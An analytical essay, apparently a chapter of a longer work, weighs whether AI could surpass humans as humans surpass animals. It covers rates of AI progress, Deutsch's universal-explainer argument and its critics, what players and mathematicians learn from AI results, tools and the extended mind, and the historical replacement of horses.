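From 2022 to 2025, the horizon grew eight- to tenfold a year. But a system with a twelve-hour horizon still fails half of the twelve-hour tasks, so people couldn't leave it to work alone for that long. METR is also running out of hard tasks, and it regards results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks 100 hours by the end of 2026 isn't an unreasonable guess, but the current tasks couldn't confirm it.

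The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows fast and fairly steady progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose more slowly before 2024, but its growth doesn't seem to have sped up much since.

Neither measure can show how much AI contributes to its own progress, because companies were also spending more on chips and staff every year. If inputs grow exponentially, capability can too, even with r well below 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that improvements can come faster even as each takes more work than the last, if enough work happens in parallel and can build on earlier results.

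In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback separately. They ask how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much AI's capabilities improve when algorithms do, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. Each answer is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If the product of the three is more than 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power.

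They use a value of about 1 for the effect of research on algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. That is a poor return compared with chips, where an eighteenfold increase in effort produced a 3-million-fold improvement. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capabilities from Epoch's data, which imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

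The best available estimate is lower. Engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which is 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

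That suggests AI's help with research isn't yet making AI progress accelerate, although the calculation is very rough. It also averages over a period in which AI's help was growing, so the most recent data points may be more informative. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models.

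The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI earns more, which pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it can't show whether or when AI companies will achieve it.

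Several things could cut an acceleration short. AI may improve only some parts of AI development. If the code that runs a chip is already 50 percent efficient, for example, it can become at most twice as efficient. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so companies can't benefit from them until they have more compute. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and opposition to data centres could restrict the supply. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

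An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly first at work that a computer can check, and slowly at messier work. This is the problem of linked abilities that Chalmers raised in 2010. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also denies that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. The animal comparison requires broad progress, because an AI that was brilliant only at improving AI wouldn't surpass people the way people surpass ants. Even broad progress may take a long time to change daily life, since firms adopt technology slowly. A post on Noahpinion claims that superintelligence has already arrived and that the world remains much the same.

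Forecasts vary, partly because they are about different events. In a pilot survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave an 8 percent chance. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that some AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts may not conflict, because an AI that could build its successor on its own could still be held up by the same shortage of chips that holds up people.

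## Whether humans can understand anything that can be explained

Deutsch accepts that an AI could work far faster than people, but he doesn't think it could ever have an idea that people couldn't learn from it. If he is right, the gap between AI and people could never be like the gap between people and ants.

He set out the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview from 2022, questioned him about most of its steps, which go roughly like this:

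1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, and so is any machine that could run an AI. As hardware, they differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can add speed and memory by using the same technology as the AI.
4. Explanation has a universality of its own. A mind that can create explanations at all can, in principle, understand anything that can be explained.
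5. Humans already have this ability.
6. So "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind".

Deutsch expects only more automation, which will let people think faster, hold more in working memory, and leave routine work to machines. He doesn't think an artificial scientist will ever use a concept that humans inherently can't grasp.

Number systems illustrate what Deutsch means by universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, we can write every whole number, so a rival system might be more compact but couldn't express any additional numbers. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump, so no other mind could understand an explanation that humans can't. But the proof that the digits cover every whole number relies on an exact definition of a whole number. Nobody can give the same proof for minds without defining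 the full set of possible explanations, which nobody has done.

### What universal hardware proves

The second step is the most secure. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program one instruction at a time. Deutsch told Patel that "any" holds only if limits of time and memory are set aside, and that some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

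But an old laptop is a universal computer too, and it can't translate a sentence without a translation program. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, because people never use all of their memory at once. So on his view, apes already have universal hardware and still can't understand quantum theory, which means that universal hardware can't explain why people can. The argument has to rest on the fourth and fifth steps, which are about the mind's program.

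His claim about apes also conflicts with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory that greater capacity made human thought possible. If they are right, an ape's brain may be too small to run a human mind in any useful way.

In the book, Deutsch defends the fourth step against the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, he says, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

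The second half of that answer needs more argument. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, yet it isn't supernatural. Likewise, another kind of mind could understand something that ours can't. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, so their failure isn't evidence about minds that do. But that reply holds only if the ability to explain is all or nothing, which someone like Rees would dispute.

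Deutsch gave Patel a better argument about special hardware. If an alien brain had a part that let it grasp concepts we can't, that part would only receive signals and send out others, so engineers could build a device that did the same and connect it to a human brain. This is a good reason to think that, for any concept, we might become something that can understand it, but a weaker reason to think that people as they are now can understand everything. Chalmers would count someone with such an implant as artificial, so he and Deutsch could describe the same future in opposite terms.

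Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved his theory, and he says no experiment could refute it. He argues that people who propose a fundamental limit usually can't explain why it should exist. He accepts limits that someone can explain, such as mathematicians' proof that some propositions are undecidable, meaning no proof from the accepted starting assumptions can settle them. Even if a law of physics included a function that nobody could evaluate, he says, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties.

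But they couldn't use it to make predictions. So people could understand, in Deutsch's sense, the principles behind an AI's plan and still be unable to work out what the plan would do.

### Adding speed and memory

A person would need about 32 million years to follow a computation of 10¹⁵ steps by hand, at one step a second. That is more than five times as long as the period since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A computer that does a billion steps a second needs about 12 days.

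| Steps | By hand, one step a second | Computer, a billion steps a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³ | 17 minutes | A millionth of a second |
| 10⁶ | 12 days | A thousandth of a second |
| 10⁹ | 32 years | 1 second |
| 10¹² | 32,000 years | 17 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million years | 12 days |

Deutsch answers that the person can use a computer to get the result, but whether they understand it depends on the computation. For example, adding up every whole number from 1 to 10¹⁵ one at a time takes about 10¹⁵ steps. But the first and last numbers add up to 10¹⁵ + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on. There are 10¹⁵/2 such pairs, so multiplying that by 10¹⁵ + 1 gives the total. Someone who sees why this works understands the whole computation without adding the numbers one by one.

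Other computations have no known shortcut. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. People can understand the question and the method, but nobody can explain in a few pages why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

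Deutsch could say that a fact with no explanation leaves nothing for anyone to understand, and that he only claimed people can understand what can be explained. This protects his claim but makes it less reassuring, because an AI might know and use a huge number of such facts, and people could only take its word for them or have another machine check.

Patel doubted that human speed and memory are so easy to expand. A notebook stores more than a brain can, but its owner still has to read it at human speed and can think about only a few things at once. Brain implants might change that, but no existing implant lets anyone think at the speed of a data centre. AI already runs on that faster hardware, so people might stay behind even if they could always catch up in principle.

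### Adults who can't read a driving licence

Patel's strongest objection was that some people struggle with far simpler things than quantum theory. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. People at that level couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they can't understand quantum computing, he asked, isn't the theory of universal explainers false?

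Deutsch said they could understand it. He accepts that severe brain damage can leave someone unable to learn such things, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain. He thinks the rest lack knowledge, or don't want to do the work of acquiring it. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had no plans to learn a foreign language either, but they quickly learned one when they were forced to migrate. Someone from a culture with little interest in logic would have to learn much more than a language before taking up quantum computing, but he thinks they could do it.

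Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. He thought differences in hardware were the simplest explanation. Deutsch replied that both sets of parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. He also said that genes can influence a mind's software without fixing it for life. Patel's explanation seems more natural, since nobody has identified the trait that Deutsch's needs.

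Still, the twin studies only concern how well people do under ordinary conditions. A slow learner might eventually understand physics, and nobody has given a large group of such adults decades of excellent teaching and a strong reason to learn it. The objection therefore doesn't refute Deutsch's theory, but it does show how little the theory implies about what people will actually learn, since a person can be a universal explainer and never manage to add up a deposit slip.

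Whole societies can also leave their ability to understand things almost unused. Deutsch writes that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people", although there was nothing inadequate about their brains. If the ability can go almost unused for that long, having it doesn't guarantee that people will understand a particular AI in time to act.

### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought a faster human mind would be only a weak form of superhuman intelligence, and that there would be a stronger form that speed alone couldn't produce.

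Deutsch can agree with Vinge that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't make up for an ability it lacks. In the interview with Patel, he says that a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse in order to escape. If its mind ran a thousand times faster, it would just do the same thing faster. Deutsch would say that dogs lack the program for creating explanations and people have it. He and Vinge disagree about whether humans are also missing an ability that speed can't make up for.

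Patel tried to show that animals have a little creativity. A cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a counter and jump onto the handle, without having seen anyone do this. This looks like a guess followed by a test, which is how Deutsch describes human thinking. If cats have some creativity and people have more, another mind could have more than people do.

Deutsch attributed the cat's success to very sophisticated programs in its genes, which work in places its ancestors never saw. He pointed out that telling a scary story about a wolf takes less programming than escaping from one, yet no animal can tell the story. This real difference doesn't show that the ability arrived all at once. A small improvement could have crossed a threshold and had a large effect, as with Yudkowsky's nuclear pile.

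A gradual origin for the human ability to explain things wouldn't refute Deutsch either. People extended their number systems bit by bit until one of them could write every number. Deutsch's claim depends on whether human explanation has reached a similar point, which the examples of the dog and the cat don't show.

### Cognitive closure

Many writers think people will never understand some things. *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a review on Scientific American's former blog network, calls Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional". The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn have given more careful reasons for expecting a limit.

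Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we can hope to solve, from mysteries, which our minds aren't built to solve. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers. The structure of a rat's brain makes the rat good at some tasks and incapable of others. Chomsky thinks the same must be true of us, since we are animals too.

McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that humans are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We know our experiences only by introspection and our neurons only by observing them, and he thinks no concept we could form from either source would connect the two. But he thinks the connection is entirely natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.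 So he doesn't appeal to the supernatural, although Deutsch's reply to Rees would suggest that he does.

The argument from rats is suggestive, but it generalises from animals that don't do science to one that does. McGinn's argument relies on a single problem, and people have sometimes solved problems that earlier thinkers considered hopeless. Still, he gives a specific reason why we might be stuck, which is what Deutsch asks of anyone who claims there is a limit to what humans can understand.

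The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis replied to this tradition in *The End of Science?* (2020). They think Chomsky and McGinn fail to distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from those of a brain with help. People extend their minds with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and one another, and there is no obvious end to the new ways they can combine these aids. Anyone who says a problem will always be a mystery would therefore have to show that no combination of aids could bring us closer to solving it.

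Boudry and his co-authors also distinguish having an accurate theory from finding it intuitive. Conitzer worried that physicists still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, but their theory of it is extremely accurate. On this view, the example shows only that people can have an accurate theory of something they can't imagine.

This reply works well against anyone who infers a limit on science directly from a limit on the brain. But it doesn't prove that people with tools can understand everything, and it sets the other side a standard that nobody could meet. It also faces a difficulty if the tools include an advanced AI. If the AI forms a new concept, designs the experiments and predicts their results, the people and the AI together have a theory, but the people may understand very little of it.

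One way to test whether people understand an idea they learned from an AI is to see whether they can use it on a new problem without the AI's help. Researchers have tried something like this with chess grandmasters.

### What players learn from superhuman programs

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas behind its moves. They kept the ideas that they could teach to another AI with examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

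They then tested four top grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that called for the same ideas, without seeing AlphaZero's answers. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

So people can learn at least some things that a superhuman system discovered on its own. But four players are too few to measure how well the method works. The researchers also selected ideas that were teachable, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, and the knowledge that nobody managed to turn into a lesson matters most for cognitive closure.

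*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each one was. Players began to choose significantly better moves after superhuman Go programs arrived in 2016. They also played more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than the new moves players made before 2016.

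The timing makes it likely that the players learned from the programs. It doesn't show how much they understood, because a professional can copy a program's move without knowing why it works. Even a move that no professional had played before may have been copied from a program.

Both games are well suited to learning from a machine. The players already knew the rules and the aim, could see as many examples as they liked, and could quickly find out by playing whether an idea worked. They improved a lot but still couldn't beat the programs they had learned from.

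### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

Mathematics should fit Deutsch's view even better, because a proof is supposed to show why something is true. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-written solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give an infinite value.

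The AI answered that it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the example as a vortex that spirals towards a central point and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that engineers don't need to worry, because the result doesn't affect the situations in which they use the equations.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 740 years to read it all. But their proof is 166 pages long, and nobody has to repeat the search to understand it, as Deutsch would expect.

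OpenAI's system spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Lean tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which a computer can do without understanding the subject. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that this check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but that the result still had to withstand further scrutiny.

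Two weeks later, few mathematicians doubted the proof, but hardly any claimed to have learned much from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Lean code had compiled and mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct, but it didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how its ideas connected to others.

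Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He isn't a neutral judge, since he had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpoge of Anthropic, who announced the Riemann proof in November. But he said his own preliminary results, which he had also produced with a lot of help from AI, weren't very well written either, although at least the introduction had all the key ideas.

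The missing understanding has practical value. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Knowing only that the equations can break down doesn't provide those tools.

None of this is much evidence for cognitive closure, though. The mathematicians were complaining about bad writing, and Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. They also had only two weeks with it, and difficult proofs by people can take years to absorb.

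### Hundreds of proofs at once

A month later, the problem was the volume of results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

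*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the claims four days after the release. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent of the results (156) had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

The proof checker Lean will certify a valid proof even if it proves the wrong theorem. Suppose the problem is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and someone accidentally adds "and below 100" when translating it into Lean. The proof becomes easy and passes every check, but the famous problem is still unsolved. To catch the mistake, a person has to understand the question and its definitions, which is usually far easier than understanding the proof. So where a checker like Lean exists, people can verify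 work that they couldn't have done and can't yet follow, but there is no such checker for a medical treatment or an economic policy.

The results without certificates are less secure. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the panel hadn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

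Even if every proof is correct, people may not have time to understand them all. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, or 47 days if the model produced them one after another. If a team of specialists needed a month to understand each result, one team would need 31 years for all of them. The month is only a guess, and both the specialists and the model can work on many results in parallel.

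Deutsch claims that people can understand any given explanation. That doesn't mean they can understand all of them, just as being able to read any book in a library doesn't mean you can read the whole library. People could fall further behind AI every year even if no idea was too hard for them.

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results, and people edited one of the most important papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Future models might write better explanations themselves. But they may improve less at explaining than at proving, for the reason Karpathy gives for AI's uneven abilities, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a reader has understood it.

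### Deutsch's test for general intelligence

Deutsch has long denied that systems like these think as people do. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he called AI and artificial general intelligence almost opposites. He thinks an AI has to be obedient, while creative people are disobedient. He said a chess champion can write a book about how they won, but a program that beats the champion can't, because it doesn't know what it has done. He also said AI couldn't create anything new, although it might find new implications of knowledge people had put into it.

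The mathematics of 2026 makes that last claim hard to defend. Deutsch could say that a proof only draws out the implications of known axioms, but so do proofs by people. His remark about the chess champion has held up better. Gómez-Serrano complained that the Navier–Stokes paper didn't explain what mattered and why, as a human expert could.

Deutsch has said what would change his mind. On 24 September 2025, he remotely joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was on stage at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be a definitive test.

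Deutsch considers the story behind the discovery an essential part of the test. He says human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). By that standard, the Navier–Stokes proof isn't enough, because OpenAI chose the problem, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues object to the company calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

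An AI could probably fail this test and still leave people far behind. Deutsch wouldn't call it a general intelligence if it never chose a problem of its own, but that might not matter to its owners if it solved every problem they gave it.

### Equal minds and unequal power

If an AI did pass, Deutsch would regard it as a person. According to Audible's listing for a February interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), he believes that such systems will pose no greater risk than humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he said that humans and AIs would always be equal "in every important sense".

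The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants for the sake of argument that human intelligence has universal reach, but argues that robots could still be capable of exterminating us because people have plenty of weaknesses here and now. He says this would surely be one important sense in which humans and robots weren't equal. A reader reproduced this reply, which comes from an earlier book, in the comments on Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). Häggström added that if being a universal explainer could protect humanity from an army of robots, it should also make it impossible for him to lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

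The reader objected that Deutsch had never argued that universal explainers can't be wiped out. That's fair, and Häggström's example doesn't count against the claim that people can understand whatever an AI can. With enough time and a good teacher, Häggström could understand all of Carlsen's moves after the game, though he would still have lost. But the example does count against "in every important sense", because losing control of the future would be important even if we understood how it had happened.

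In the same discussion, a supporter of Deutsch's views estimates that an AI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people working on the problem. The supporter meant this to sound unthreatening, but a company with enough chips could then have the equivalent of a million researchers, or an army of hackers, all working towards one goal.

Deutsch himself doesn't think that universality guarantees success. When Patel asked him why research seemed to have become less productive over the past 50 years, he blamed mistakes in academic culture, which he thought people could undo. But he added that even with unlimited horizons, we might get nowhere or start declining tomorrow.

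## Tools and the record of technological progress

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human capability is open-ended and that biology doesn't set its limit, because people have become enormously more powerful over tens of thousands of years while their brains have barely changed. People who make the animal comparison can accept most of this history. But they can point out that a human mind was using the tools all along, and that AI might use the tools too.

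### The same brains with better tools

The argument from tools goes roughly like this:

1. People today have nearly the same brains as people who lived tens of thousands of years ago.
2. People today have far more power.
3. So the extra power came mainly from knowledge, tools and institutions rather than from better brains.
4. AI is one more tool.
5. So better AI makes people more capable, and the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

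According to Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?*, our brains haven't improved since people first behaved in recognisably modern ways. Instead, as in Henrich's account, the stock of shared knowledge grew, and so did the number of connected people adding to it. Scott Alexander mentions evidence, which he treats as unconfirmed, that evolution favoured higher intelligence after people took up farming. Even if that's right, it can't explain much of the growth in human power, because a child whose grandparents were hunter-gatherers can grow up to be an airline pilot.

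The average American uses energy at a rate of about 9,000 watts, counting industry and transport as well as the home, while a human body runs on about 100. The difference reflects growth in what Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call "techne". They distinguish it from intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and define it as a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts.

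The third step seems right, since something that stays the same can't explain a change. But that doesn't make it unimportant. British wheat yields have roughly tripled since 1945 with the same sunlight, so sunlight explains none of the increase, even though wheat can't grow without it.

Suppose that power is the ability of a mind multiplied by the quality of its tools. A forager with a mind of 1 and tools of 1 has a power of 1. A modern person with the same mind and tools of 1,000 has a power of 1,000, all of the increase coming from tools. A mind of 10 with those tools would have a power of 10,000. If power were the sum instead, the better mind would raise it only from 1,001 to 1,010. Human history fits both formulas, because no one has ever had tools of 1,000 and a mind of 10. The little we know from other species fits multiplication better, since a chimpanzee gains almost nothing from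 access to a library.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step, that AI is one more tool. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: limits of computation in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. More computing power helps most with the first kind. Researchers can't use it to learn how patients will respond to a drug that no one has tried, and there may be little room to improve on the best prose we have. Narayanan therefore treats chess as an exception.

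### Where the mind ends

Some philosophers go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and count certain tools as part of their user's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen, so they often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

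In their best-known example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They limit this claim to sources used the way Otto uses his notebook, which he always has with him, can search easily and trusts. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

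Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind makes little difference to what he can do, since he can use it to find the museum either way.

The example of Otto's notebook is more useful for showing what changes when the tool is an AI. The notebook stores conclusions he has already reached. Suppose it could also decide which exhibition he would enjoy, plan the trip and buy the ticket. Otto and the notebook together would be more capable than before, but Otto would be doing less of the thinking. He also wouldn't have accepted the notebook's conclusions in advance, because he wouldn't have known what they were. Someone could still call the result Otto's extended mind, but that wouldn't tell us whether Otto was adding anything.

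François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC benchmarks, made a related argument against the intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He claims that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in our civilisation. A person who grew up alone in the wild would have an ordinary brain but few of the abilities we associate with one. Chollet concludes that a better artificial brain wouldn't be enough to set off an explosion, because a brain is only one part of the system that solves problems, and the other parts would limit what it could do. He thinks science has advanced at a fairly steady pace even though civilisation has long been improving itself, with ever more researchers.

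The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) questions his emphasis on individual brains. It argues that if a large computing system pursues its goals coherently, it matters little whether we describe it as one agent or a hundred. A company that ran a million copies of an AI would have something closer to a society than to a lone genius.

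A bigger problem for Chollet's argument is that AI can also use the intelligence stored in books and software. Developers have trained AI on a large part of it, and today's systems can search the web and run programs. If most of our intelligence is external, an AI may need to match only the smaller part inside our heads to use the rest as we do. It would still lack what nobody has written down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an account of the normal-technology view that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, notes that much of an organisation's knowledge is secret or unwritten.

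### The part that no tool replaced

The rival reading of history also assumes that the human brain stayed the same. Tools made people stronger and faster, but people still thought at the same speed when deciding how to use them. Perhaps progress would have been much quicker if thinking had sped up too.

Better tools can make a machine that thinks quickly more valuable, because thinking then takes up a larger share of the work. Suppose a chemist spends nine hours measuring a sample and one hour thinking about the result. Thinking ten times as fast would save 54 minutes, or 9 percent of the total time. If a new instrument cut the measuring to six minutes, faster thinking would still save 54 minutes, but the whole job would take only 66, so the saving would be 82 percent.

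Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the ones holding it back, since earlier technology has already captured many of those gains. Regulation or other outside constraints often slow the remaining parts. In law, faster work can lead both sides to produce more of it. Air traffic control, another of their examples, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though everyone can see the drawbacks, so thinking harder about the problem wouldn't fix it.

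Both descriptions can be accurate, because fields differ in how much of the work is thinking. In mathematics almost all of it is, which may be part of why AI has advanced so quickly there. In drug development, a company has to wait to see whether patients get better.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simpler reason to think the past is a poor guide. In Ashoka University's *A world where human intelligence is no longer the pinnacle*, he says earlier automation replaced manual work, and that people had never built machines to do their thinking. That's too strong. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title, and offices full of people did arithmetic by hand for astronomers, insurers and armies. Electronic machines took over that work completely. But arithmetic was only part of a larger job, and people still had to choose the problem, set up the calculation and decide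 what the answer meant.

I think the most important limit of the historical argument is that people have never built a tool that could do all of a person's cognitive work, only tools that outperform them at particular kinds of thinking. We therefore can't learn from earlier tools whether such a tool will exist or what would happen if it did.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain the users of AI by changing what that role involves. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this change to the industrial revolution, which also redefined work almost completely. Specifying exactly what is wanted is already a surprisingly large part of the job when people hire an outside firm to write software.

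Whether people keep doing that work depends partly on how good AI becomes at it. An AI that could interview a customer, notice what they had forgotten to mention and check the finished product would be doing specification too. Second Thoughts concludes that the normal-technology view rests mostly on a prediction that there's no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice by people to keep themselves in charge even when it would be tempting not to. History somewhat supports the prediction but gives much less support for the choice, since no earlier tool could have taken over the supervision.

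Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. In a note to AI as Normal Technology, they add that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### What happened to horses

Horses are one large group of workers that machines did replace almost entirely. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased demand for them. Horses pulled the steel ploughs and mechanical reapers that helped farmers cultivate far more land. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses usually still hauled them to and from the station. The American census and Department of Agriculture counts show what happened next, though the figures are approximate because they cover mainly farm animals.

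| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 1840 | 4.3 million |
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

Better ploughs made a horse's pulling more valuable, but tractors did the pulling in the horse's place. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 3 million by 1950, and farmers stopped breeding horses to replace the ones that died.

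The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived. He writes that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. This is a serious problem for the argument that people will always have work because there will always be something useful left to do, since that work may pay too little to live on.

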